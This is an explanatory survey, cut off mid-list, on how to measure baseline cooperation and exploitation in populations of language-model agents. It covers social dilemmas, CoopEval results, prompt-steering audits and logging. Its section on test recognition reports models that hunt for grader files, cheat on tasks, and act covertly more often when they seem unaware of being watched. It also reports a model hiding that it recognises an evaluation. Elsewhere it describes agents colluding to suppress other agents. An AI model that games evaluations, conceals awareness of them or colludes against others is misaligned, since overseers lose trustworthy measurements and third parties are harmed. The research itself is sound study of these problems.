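# Measuring exploitation and cooperation in unmodified populations of AI agents

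## Agent populations, social dilemmas and why a baseline is needed

To study populations of AI agents, researchers place several agents in a shared setting, such as an economic game or a simulated social network, and record whether the agents cooperate or take advantage of one another. The result is an unmodified baseline if the researchers do not retrain the agents for the study, insert agents with special instructions or add a rule that promotes cooperation. Even an ordinary prompt steers an agent a little, so the distinction between modified and unmodified is not exact. Most of the agents run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and most of the games come from economics, where researchers have long used them to study people. The practical motive for studying AI agents this way is newer than the games. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde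 imagines a platform where agents from different providers buy services from one another, share resources and negotiate, and where the platform's designer may have little control over what the agents pursue.

### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself turns a text, the prompt, into more text and keeps nothing afterwards. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes the model as "stateless and stochastic" because it samples a new answer at every call, and anything that looks like memory is text that another program has put back into the prompt. This program is the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, whose tasks include building prompts, processing answers, calling external tools and managing state.

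At each turn, an agent's harness typically assembles a prompt from the standing instructions (the system prompt, which may contain a persona or a goal), a description of the available tools, and any memory of earlier events. If the model's reply names a tool in the prescribed format, such as one that sends a message or pays into a fund, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), the word "agent" now mostly refers to systems in which the model itself chooses the actions and their order. Many game experiments use the word more loosely, for very simple agents that receive one prompt, make one choice and have no tools.

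Two agents with the same model can behave quite differently, so naming the model is not enough to identify the agents a study tested. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let fifty agents communicate freely on three simulated social platforms. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. The researchers gave some agents another agent's persona or memory and compared their behaviour with the donor's. Across twenty pairs, either transplant moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memory having a slightly larger effect than persona. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see and found that longer histories reduced cooperation.

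### What makes several agents a population

Agents form a population once the actions of one change what the others face, even if they never communicate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an online service that accepts a limited number of requests and serves many AI assistants, each working for a different user. Every request one assistant makes leaves less capacity for the others. Something similar has already happened by accident, when crawlers competing to download training data took small code-hosting websites offline.

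Testing agents one at a time and inferring the group's behaviour would take far fewer resources than testing the whole group, but the inference sometimes fails badly. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), an isolated agent judged certain alerts almost identically, but a population of such agents reached sharply different decisions about them. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, identified when one such inference fails. Their agents decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share the post did so itself with a probability of at most 0.01. When it saw 20 of 100 share, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Predictions from single-agent tests matched the full simulations, including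 their tipping points, only when they accounted for the number of contacts. This result supports testing agents individually, but these agents had no memory and answered one yes-or-no question at a time, so the prompts the researchers measured contained everything the agents could respond to. That is not guaranteed for agents that have a history of dealing with one another.

### The games

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest setting in which cooperation and self-interest pull apart. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With the customary payoffs (A's first, B's second) the game looks like this:

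| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, the argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs.

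Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, that is, the only combination of choices where no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it can be bad for everyone, as this one is. A game can also have many equilibria.

When a game is repeated, defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p*, and both players use the "grim" strategy, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Continued cooperation earns each player 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who instead defects from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is 1/2 or more; at *p* = 0.9 the totals are 30 and 14. This result depends on the chance of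 a further round. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people mostly ignore this argument until the final few rounds. Even when the last round is not known in advance, both players always defecting remains an equilibrium alongside the cooperative one. Since theory permits both outcomes, we can only find out which one a given set of agents will reach by observing them.

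The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of *n* players may keep an endowment or pay it into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by a factor between 1 and *n* and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player version whose payoffs correspond to an endowment of 1 and a factor of 1.5. Each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. A lone free-rider gets 2, while the two contributors get 1 each. Contributing nothing is the equilibrium because each unit paid in returns only half a unit to the payer.

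In a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, a pasture or the rate-limited service above, users are tempted to take too much. Each user's take leaves less for the others, and heavy use can destroy the resource's capacity to recover. A fisher gets the whole benefit of an extra fish but bears only a share of the damage. All three games are social dilemmas because each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone loses if all players do so.

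### Cooperation, and exploitation that depends on it

In these games, an agent cooperates when it takes an action that lowers its own payoff but raises the group's total payoff. One agent exploits another when it gains because the other cooperated with it or trusted it, and the other ends up worse off than a stated benchmark. *Fig* (2026), a study of agents in a catalogue of games, defines exploitation differently, as the use of "a loophole, oversight, unintended affordance" or a gap between the stated rules and the enforced ones, and excludes ordinary competent play. Under that definition, an agent that uses a scoring bug without hurting anyone would count as exploiting, while one that defects on a trusting partner within the rules might well not. Counts of exploitation cannot be compared across studies that define it so differently.

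A single pair of agents shows how exploitation and cooperation are connected. If both defect, each gets a payoff of 1, which serves as the benchmark. If A cooperates while B defects, B's payoff rises to 5 and A's falls to 0. B gains only because A cooperates. *SODE* (2026), which tests how agents adapt to their opponents, accordingly labels the four outcomes by both players' moves (CC, CD, DC, DD) and treats the agent that cooperated in CD as the exploited one.

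Over ten rounds, the total amount of cooperation can hide this entirely. If A always cooperates and B always defects, half of all decisions are cooperative, and the payoffs are 0 and 50. If they take turns cooperating while the other defects, half of all decisions are still cooperative, but each earns 25.

Language-model agents do produce such one-sided outcomes. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents announced their intended moves before acting. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive dish. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all defect by ordering the expensive one. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 on average, less than the 2 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. The researchers attribute the gap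 to the Llama agent trusting the announcements when the GPT agents did not. In the contract games of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents playing the customer matched or beat the payoff of a cooperative reference customer, but only by frequently breaking their agreements with cooperative suppliers. These agents were also hard to exploit, since they nearly always retaliated when the other side defected first. An agent can therefore earn well and resist exploitation while still exploiting those who cooperate.

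### Three kinds of failure, and the people outside the game

Hammond, Chan and colleagues' report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), sorts the failures of groups of agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective. The report's example is a driving simulation in which two models share the goal of letting an ambulance through. The researchers fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on the American convention of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of yielding to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

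Conflict arises when agents' objectives only partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could have done better without any other doing worse. Examples include mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the collapse of a shared resource. For the second, their report cites GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which even the best of 15 language models sustained a shared fishery, pasture or river in only 54% of cases. But when A cooperates and B defects in the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs of 0 and 5 are on the frontier, because A cannot do better without B doing worse. A researcher who looks only for inefficient outcomes will therefore miss this exploitation, which is a good reason to measure exploitation separately.

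Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually in secret and at someone else's expense. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which is evidence of collusion but not proof. These algorithms were far simpler than language-model agents, but the same incentives apply to both. The payoff table above can describe two sellers as well as two prisoners. For the sellers, "cooperate" means keeping the price high, and the payoff of 3 each is the cartel's profit. The table leaves out the customers who pay the high price.

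*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) shows this sort of harm in a game played by four language-model agents. The agents gathered apples, which grew faster if somebody cleaned a river, and any agent could freeze a neighbour for five steps. Two of them colluded and spared each other. The main damage was the suppression of the other two agents, and the colluders' own gains mattered less. Scoring only how the colluders treated each other would have shown restraint and missed the harm to the others. Tewolde concludes more generally that evaluators have to identify who benefits and who loses, and should not treat more cooperation as safer in itself.

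### Why a baseline matters

The value of a safeguard, such as a reputation system or a contract, is the difference between outcomes measured with it and without it. In the clearest recent example, Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play the same social dilemmas with and without an added mechanism. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the outcome in which everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome.

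| Condition | Score | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own histories traced further back | 0.227 | 0.155 |
| Reputation, recent interactions only | 0.321 | 0.249 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.515 |
| Mediation (a third party may choose for the players) | 0.695 | 0.623 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.801 | 0.729 |

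The score of 0.801 would be hard to interpret without the first row. If the same agents had reached 0.75 without contracts, contracts would have added almost nothing. The baseline also depends on which agents are tested. GPT-4o, the most dated model in this set, was the only one that sometimes cooperated without a mechanism, and Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work in which older models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A safeguard tested on models that already tend to cooperate has less room to show an effect, so a baseline borrowed from another study, or from last year's models, will misstate the safeguard's effect.

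Experiments with people followed the same plan much earlier. *Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that in public goods games without punishment, initial cooperation collapses and free-riding dominates after several rounds. Cooperation held once participants could pay to punish the previous round's free-riders. But the net gain was low after the costs of punishing and being punished, and punishment paid off only after many rounds. A comparison with the baseline has to cover payoffs as well as the number of cooperative choices, or an expensive safeguard will look better than it is.

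Undisturbed behaviour can also help forecast what a population will do under pressure. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* introduced a committed minority of agents that always argued for one decision. The researchers used runs without these agents to calibrate a response function that predicted how far the population would shift, including in groups of 24 and 48. Average behaviour in those populations drifted back towards its original level once the committed agents were gone, even after thirty rounds. If a population can settle into either of two lasting states, a baseline taken in one of them would probably be a poorer guide.

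## Setting up a baseline without intervention

Before running a baseline, researchers have to decide what counts as an intervention. The three conditions for an unmodified baseline cover retraining, planted or steered agents, and mechanisms, and a study can meet one but break another.

### Three senses of "unmodified"

The condition on retraining rules out further training for the study, such as the fine-tuning that gave two driving models opposite conventions for ambulances. The models are still not neutral, because their developers have already trained them to follow instructions and, increasingly, to reason, which affects how they play. Tewolde and colleagues found that even models that answered without reasoning first defected, and they speculate that the cause is training on reasoning written by other models. A baseline with released models includes the effects of this earlier training,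 which is reasonable if the aim is to learn how deployed agents will behave.

The condition on planted agents excludes agents given a special task, like the committed minority in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* that always argued for one decision. Steering is harder to spot because it can reach every agent through the shared prompt. If a researcher tells all the agents to value fairness, no agent stands out, but the runs no longer show how much the agents value fairness by default.

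The condition on mechanisms needs the most care because every setting has rules, and some may happen to support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues offer a usable criterion for games with an equilibrium that is bad for everyone and another outcome that would give every player more. In such a game, a rule is a cooperation mechanism if adding it lets the players reach those better payoffs in an equilibrium. Repeating the game with an unknown end meets the criterion because players can threaten to stop cooperating, but letting them talk beforehand does not, because defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever anyone has said.

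This criterion comes from game theory, but language models may react to talk that in theory should make no difference, as the Llama agent did when it trusted the GPT agents' announcements and lost points. So a researcher still has to report a communication channel, even though it is not a mechanism in this sense. Studies also differ in what they include in the baseline. *The Memory Curse* uses the same four dilemmas as Tewolde and colleagues but repeats them in every condition, whereas Tewolde and colleagues treat repetition as an intervention. The two studies' baseline cooperation rates are therefore not comparable.

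### Choices that every baseline contains

Agents need some instructions, and the goal matters most. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own total points, following the standard assumption that points capture everything a player cares about. An agent that also valued its partner's points might face no dilemma. But when agents are given this goal, defection partly reflects obedience to the instruction. A researcher can leave the goal out to see what the models do by default, but then it is unclear what the agents were trying to achieve, so a low contribution is harder to interpret.

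The horizon includes how long the game lasts, what the agents know about its end, and how much of the past they see. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated condition, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, which makes five rounds on average, and agents saw the last three. *The Memory Curse* used a continuation factor of 0.99, equivalent to an average of a hundred rounds, and showed agents between 0 and 80 past rounds. An agent that sees no history cannot retaliate, so its repeated game is close to a series of separate games.

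How a run ends also matters. Tewolde and colleagues always played 15 rounds and weighted each round's payoffs by the chance that the game would have lasted that long (1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on). They chose this over randomly deciding after each round whether to continue, which would have made some runs much longer than others. They warn against the unweighted average that some recent studies use, because it means agents are scored on a different game from the one they read about.

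Experimenters also choose whether to give agents personas. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a three-player public goods game in which the experimenter sets the multiplication factor, the language and each agent's personality. Leaving the persona blank is also a choice, because the agent then behaves in the manner its developer trained into it. Whether a persona breaks the baseline depends on the research question. Making most agents selfish would spoil a general study of contributions to a public good, but it is necessary for a study of selfish agents.

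The remaining choice is which models interact. Agents that share a model may behave alike, but in a mixed population one model can gain from another's cooperation, as happened in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment.

### CoopEval's control condition

In CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, the condition without a mechanism is a good model for a control because it differs from the other conditions only in that respect. The six participants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model played every other model and copies of itself, and the researchers ran each combination three times. The prompts did not name the games or any well-known strategy, and the actions had labels such as A0 and A1.

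Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, CoopEval includes two less familiar dilemmas. In the traveler's dilemma, each of two players names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives their own number minus 2. Naming 4 against a partner's 5 earns 6 points, and players have the same incentive to undercut each other until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. The investor gains by investing only if the second player shares, but the second player always earns more by keeping everything.

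The table gives the average payoff in each game without a mechanism. The last column rescales this payoff so that 0 is the payoff when all agents defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate.

| Game | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate | Average without a mechanism | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1.097 | 0.10 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.5 | 1.017 | 0.03 |
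| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2.185 | 0.06 |
| Trust game | 4 | 10 | 4.556 | 0.09 |

The average of the last column is the baseline score of about 0.07. In two of the games, we can calculate how often agents cooperated from their payoffs. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the cooperation rate. An average of 1.097 means that agents cooperated in about 9.7% of decisions. GPT-4o made a sixth of the decisions and cooperated in about half of them, which accounts for about 8 of the 9.7 percentage points. In the public goods game, the payoffs imply a cooperation rate of 3.4%, nearly all of it from GPT-4o, which contributed about one time in five.

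There was also some exploitation that the average doesn't show. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o earned 0.72, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while the other five earned between 1.06 and 1.28. But GPT-4o's cooperation may have come from the answer format rather than goodwill. Each agent gave a percentage for every action, and the harness drew one action at random according to those percentages. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one action was always better but still submitted a mixture to "stay unpredictable".

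As a check, the researchers added a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if the others cooperate too. Agents averaged 3.67 points without a mechanism and 4.96 when they could see their partners' recent record. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium. Agents therefore sometimes fail to cooperate because they coordinate poorly, even when they have nothing to gain by free-riding.

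The near-zero baseline is convincing for these models from 2024 and 2025 because the result is so consistent across games. It may not hold for agents with a different goal.

### The PIMMUR audit

CoopEval's prompts are unusually spare. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) describes common practice, based on an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies meeting it |
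|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents actually do | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions do not push agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot work out the experiment from its instructions | 37.7% |
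| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data about people | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six.

To check for minimal control, the audit team used a test that suits any baseline. An instruction is steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported phenomenon would probably disappear. "Show confirmation bias" is therefore steering, while "Interact with your neighbours" is not, because a study of rumours needs it. Six language models applied the test to the published prompts and on average classified 50.6% of them as constraining the outcome. This is a rough estimate, because the individual models ranged from 27% to 72% and their agreement with human judges on 33 simulations was only moderate (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models tended to count personality traits as steering when people did not. However,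 one of the audit's experiments confirms that steering instructions can change results. The team reran a study of fake news whose prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Deleting that instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%.

To test whether the models were unaware of what was being studied, the team gave the six models each study's instructions and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. A study passed if fewer than half of the models recognised the experiment. Studies of public goods and shared resources did especially badly, with only 10.5% passing. When each model's answer is counted separately, the pass rate is 8.8%. The percentages suggest that the team could assess the prompts of only 19 of the 28 studies in this group, so 10.5% amounts to two studies. The sample is small, but the result is plausible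 for such well-known games.

The audit concerns claims about human society, and *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly excludes studies of how a given collection of machines behaves, so the principles apply differently to a baseline of AI agents. A hundred identical copies of one model are a poor substitute for a hundred people, but they may be exactly what we need to study if a company plans to deploy a hundred copies. Realism does not apply for a similar reason, since the agents need not resemble people. Minimal control still applies in full, because we learn little about the agents from a baseline that the prompt has produced. It is less clear how unawareness should apply.

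### Recognising the game and recognising the test

A model may recognise the game it is playing, for example that a story about neighbours and a shared fund is a public goods problem. It may also infer that it is being tested, that researchers are watching, and that its choice has no real consequences.

Prior knowledge of a game makes a model a poor stand-in for people who have never heard of it. This is less of a problem when the AI population is itself the subject of study, because deployed agents will have the same knowledge, although a model might repeat published results instead of responding to its situation. Prior knowledge is easy to check for. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed 14 models the instructions of a coordination experiment, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what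 the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified the game and the best move, but fewer predicted the outcome.

Recognising the test is more serious, because a model may then behave differently from how it would in use. Developers train models by scoring their answers, so a model can learn to produce whatever seems likely to score well. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that reason about what the grader will reward and search for files with names such as "grader.py". In a public goods game, a model that suspects a test of character might contribute more than usual, while one that suspects a game theory exam might give the textbook answer and contribute nothing.

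Experiments outside social dilemmas show that models' behaviour changes with their awareness of being evaluated. Hobbhahn reports that models acted covertly and harmfully more often when researchers removed this awareness, and less often when researchers added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that sensitivity to tests can appear from one model version to the next.

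*The PIMMUR Principles* reports a simulation of friendships and enmities among a group of agents. A classic theory predicts "balanced" groups of three, in which, for instance, two friends share an enemy. When the set-up made the theory easy to recognise, 60.7% of outcomes were balanced, and some agents cited the theory in their reasoning. In a redesigned version, where agents had to infer relationships from conversation, 34.4% were balanced. The redesign also changed what the agents knew about one another, so recognition may not explain the whole difference.

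Agents can recognize that they are being evaluated without saying so, so researchers cannot rule out recognition by searching transcripts for it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

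Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a detector that reads the internal activations of six open-weight models. They built it from 16 pairs of short prompts that placed the model in conversation with either a real user or an AI evaluator, then tested whether it could separate ordinary user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. In every model, at the best layer, the detector ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random conversation more than 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the detector's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention one. Differences in topic and style between the conversations and benchmark questions may account for part of the separation, but an agent's failure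 to mention a test is still weak evidence that it is unaware of one.

A better check is to run the baseline twice, once with a sentence announcing a test, as peralice did, and once without, and compare the cooperation rates. If they differ, the agents respond to being tested, and the baseline may not carry over to real use. If they match, the agents may still have recognised the test in both conditions.

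### Should researchers measure games or the abilities behind them?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that another round of prisoner's dilemma experiments is unlikely to help. Behaviour in simple games shows little about behaviour in complex situations, and in complex games it is hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Agents react strongly to framing unrelated to the game's structure, and they have probably seen the famous games in training. They may also be too weak at pursuing goals for "cooperation" to mean much, so incompetence could be mistaken for safety. Artificial scenarios also make it difficult to control for agents recognising that they are being tested.

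Tilli proposes to measure the properties that produce cooperation or its failure. Some are capabilities, which concern what an agent can do, and others are propensities, which concern what it tends to do. An agent may be able to deceive, for example, without being inclined to. The list has five groups:

- basic motives, such as altruism, spite and patience
- models of oneself and others, including the ability to judge who is trustworthy
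- communication and commitment, such as keeping a promise at a cost
- responses to norms, including willingness to sanction those who break them
- strategic skill, such as finding equilibria and resisting exploitation

Researchers would first establish how a property affects the outcome of interactions and then measure to what extent particular agents have it. They could test one property with many tasks, some of which agents may find harder to recognise as tests than a complete social dilemma.

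CoopEval's results support part of this critique. GPT-4o's random choices looked like cooperation, a problem the Cooperative AI Foundation warns about. Nearly every newer model defects in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the game no longer distinguishes between them. But the claim that models are strategically weak is dated. The models in CoopEval mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by equilibrium reasoning. When asked to write contracts for the public goods game, they made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did, in 94% of their proposals.

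The main reason to study whole populations is that some properties belong to no single agent. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends an experiment in which agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a list. Both gained if the names matched and lost if they did not. The populations settled on shared names, and they favoured some names over others even where agents tested alone had shown no preference, so measuring only individual preferences would not have predicted this collective bias. Its strength and direction depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, some populations abandoned an agreed name for a "stronger" one although nobody had planted any agents to argue for it.

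Barrie and Törnberg object that the simulation's code produces the agreement, because it makes an agent discard all other names after a match. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule applies equally to all names and acts on one pair at a time, so it cannot explain why an entire population favours one name. Their answer is persuasive for the bias but less so for the convergence, which the rule plainly helps. The game shows that groups can have tendencies their members lack, but because it gives agents no incentive to defect, it does not show that exploitation arises in this way.

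CoopEval adds evidence from social dilemmas. All the mechanisms it compares can theoretically sustain full cooperation with simple strategies, but contracts did far better than reputation in practice. Tewolde and colleagues had not expected such a wide gap, and they found it only by having the agents play each other.

The two approaches are more compatible than Tilli's title, which dismisses "another round", might suggest. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that an agent may show a property in one group but not another, and that simulations are useful for testing predictions. An unmodified baseline is most informative when it tests a prediction based on single agents, as Baumann and Starnini's simulations of political posts did.

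### A worked declaration

Suppose a laboratory wants a baseline for four agents in a public goods game. In each round, every agent receives 10 points and decides how many to contribute to a fund. The harness multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the agents. An agent that contributes *g* points when the group contributes *G* in total ends the round with 10 − *g* + 0.4*G*. Each agent gets 16 points if all contribute fully and 10 if nobody contributes, but each point contributed returns only 0.4 to the agent that contributed it. The laboratory could declare the following before the first run and leave the full prompts and logs for the published report.

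| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Models | Four copies of one released model, exact version named, no further training |
| Planted or steered agents | None; the four prompts differ only in the player's number |
| Mechanism | None: no punishment, reputation, contracts or mediator |
| Goal | "Maximise your own total points"; a second set of runs omits this sentence |
| Horizon | Ten rounds; the agents know the number |
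| Memory | Each agent sees every player's earlier contributions |
| Persona | None |
| Communication | None |
| Wording | Neutral labels; no name of a game or strategy |
| Recognition | A third set of runs announces a test; separate copies say what the set-up reminds them of |
| Benchmark for exploitation | 10 points per round, the payoff when nobody contributes |

The agents are told in advance that there are ten rounds because, with an unknown end, repetition could sustain cooperation in equilibrium and would count as a mechanism under Tewolde and colleagues' criterion. With a known end, contributing nothing remains the only equilibrium, by the same backward reasoning as in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents can still reward and retaliate, but the rules don't make cooperation rational, so any cooperation that appears comes from the agents themselves.

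The benchmark affects how the laboratory interprets a result. If two agents contribute everything and two contribute nothing, the contributors end the round with 8 points each and the free-riders with 18. This counts as exploitation because the contributors fall below the benchmark. If only one agent free-rides, it gets 22 points and the other three get 12 each. The contributors still do better than if nobody had contributed, so the free-rider has not exploited them under the declared benchmark.

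## Recording a population and counting independent observations

The declaration for the four-agent game sets out what the laboratory intends to run. The laboratory also needs a record of play from which it can reconstruct every decision, and it has to work out how many independent observations the runs provide. One run of ten rounds yields 40 contributions, but these carry less information than 40 contributions from separate games because the agents react to one another.

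### What a complete event log contains

An event log lists what happened in a run, in order. For a population of language-model agents, a complete log contains these items:

| Item | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Assembled prompt (the exact text the model received) | Checking what an agent knew when it acted |
| Raw output | Reading the reply again with a corrected parser |
| Parsed action | Calculating cooperation rates, and finding replies that the harness misread |
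| Retries, errors and default moves | Separating the model's choices from moves the harness made |
| Messages, their recipients and who read them | Telling a broken promise from one that never arrived |
| Payoffs for each agent and round | Measuring welfare and exploitation, and checking that the harness applied the rules |
| Memory before and after each turn | Tracing what an agent carried forward, and restarting or testing a copy of it |
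| Model version, sampling settings, times and token counts | Checking that two conditions differed only as planned |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and distinguishes records of a whole run, of single calls to a model or tool, and of communication between agents. A harness that logs only the model calls may record everything the agents wrote but not which agents received it.

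Raw outputs and parsed actions need separate entries because the harness can fail to turn an agent's text into a move. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), if the harness gets no readable reply in ten attempts, it enters "GREEN" so that the simulation can continue. It also writes an error message in place of the agent's reasoning, so researchers can find these moves afterwards. Formatting errors were much more frequent in the first round, which matters because it is the only round in which agents have not yet reacted to anybody.

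Recording a default action without flagging it can produce a false result. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) re-examined a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the harness recorded empty replies as defection. The model Kimi K2 had returned empty replies in 1,498 of its 1,920 decisions. In the recorded data, cooperation fell to 76% in the later rounds. Among replies that contained text, cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds and still 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15. The audit could correct the figures only because the raw replies were still available.

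Even this correction may be incomplete in a population. If the harness enters a defection for an agent that failed to answer, the agent's partners may choose to retaliate in the next round against a move the agent never made. Deleting the default move later leaves their retaliation in the data, so it is better to stop the run or flag everything that follows the default move.

The harness in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also recorded unreadable replies as defection. For one of the six models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the researchers kept a record of every decision, and none of the 40,000 replies needed a retry. For the other five they kept only the final decisions, so nobody can now reconstruct how the failures were spread across languages and payoffs, although the overall failure rate was reportedly no more than 2%. Counting these failures as defection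 can only lower the measured cooperation rate.

Prompts take up far more storage than replies, but discarding them can make failures harder to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step at which each failure became inevitable and the component responsible. With the full record, an automated method identified the right step in 30% of cases and the right component in 66%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 17% and 54%. These were failures at ordinary tasks such as answering questions and repairing software, but a researcher who wants to know which move started a collapse of cooperation faces much the same problem.

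Even with everything recorded, the method missed the decisive step in 70% of cases. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. A log can show that agent 3 stopped contributing just after agent 2 did, but not whether agent 3 would have stopped anyway.

### Replaying and branching a run

Researchers can investigate such a question by returning to the moment before the event and changing something. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system designed for this. Each log entry has an identifier, a time, the name of the component that acted and a pointer to the event that triggered it. The log also stores every model reply under a fingerprint of the complete request. To replay the run, the system repeats all the steps but takes the replies from the log, so it reaches exactly the same state without calling the model again.

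A researcher can use the same method to branch a run. The system replays the log up to a chosen event, applies a change, and calls the model only from that point on. In the public goods game, the laboratory could replay five rounds, replace agent 2's zero contribution with a full one, and let the agents continue.

The replay is exact, but the continuation is a new random draw. If the original run and one branch end differently, the difference may come from the altered contribution or from chance. The laboratory therefore needs several continuations with the change and several without it. Nakajima demonstrates the system on an investment research task and reports no experiments with populations, so the design is the only evidence that the system would be useful for studying cooperation.

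### Testing copies of the agents

Logs contain what agents did, but researchers often want to know something the agents had no occasion to show, such as whether one trusts another. Asking during the run is risky. The question and the answer enter the agent's history, and an agent that has just explained why it distrusts its neighbour may treat that neighbour differently. Alisch and colleagues, whose agents chatted freely on three simulated platforms, avoided this by questioning copies:

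1. The researchers started a world with fifty agents. Each had its own persona and an empty memory, and none had a task.
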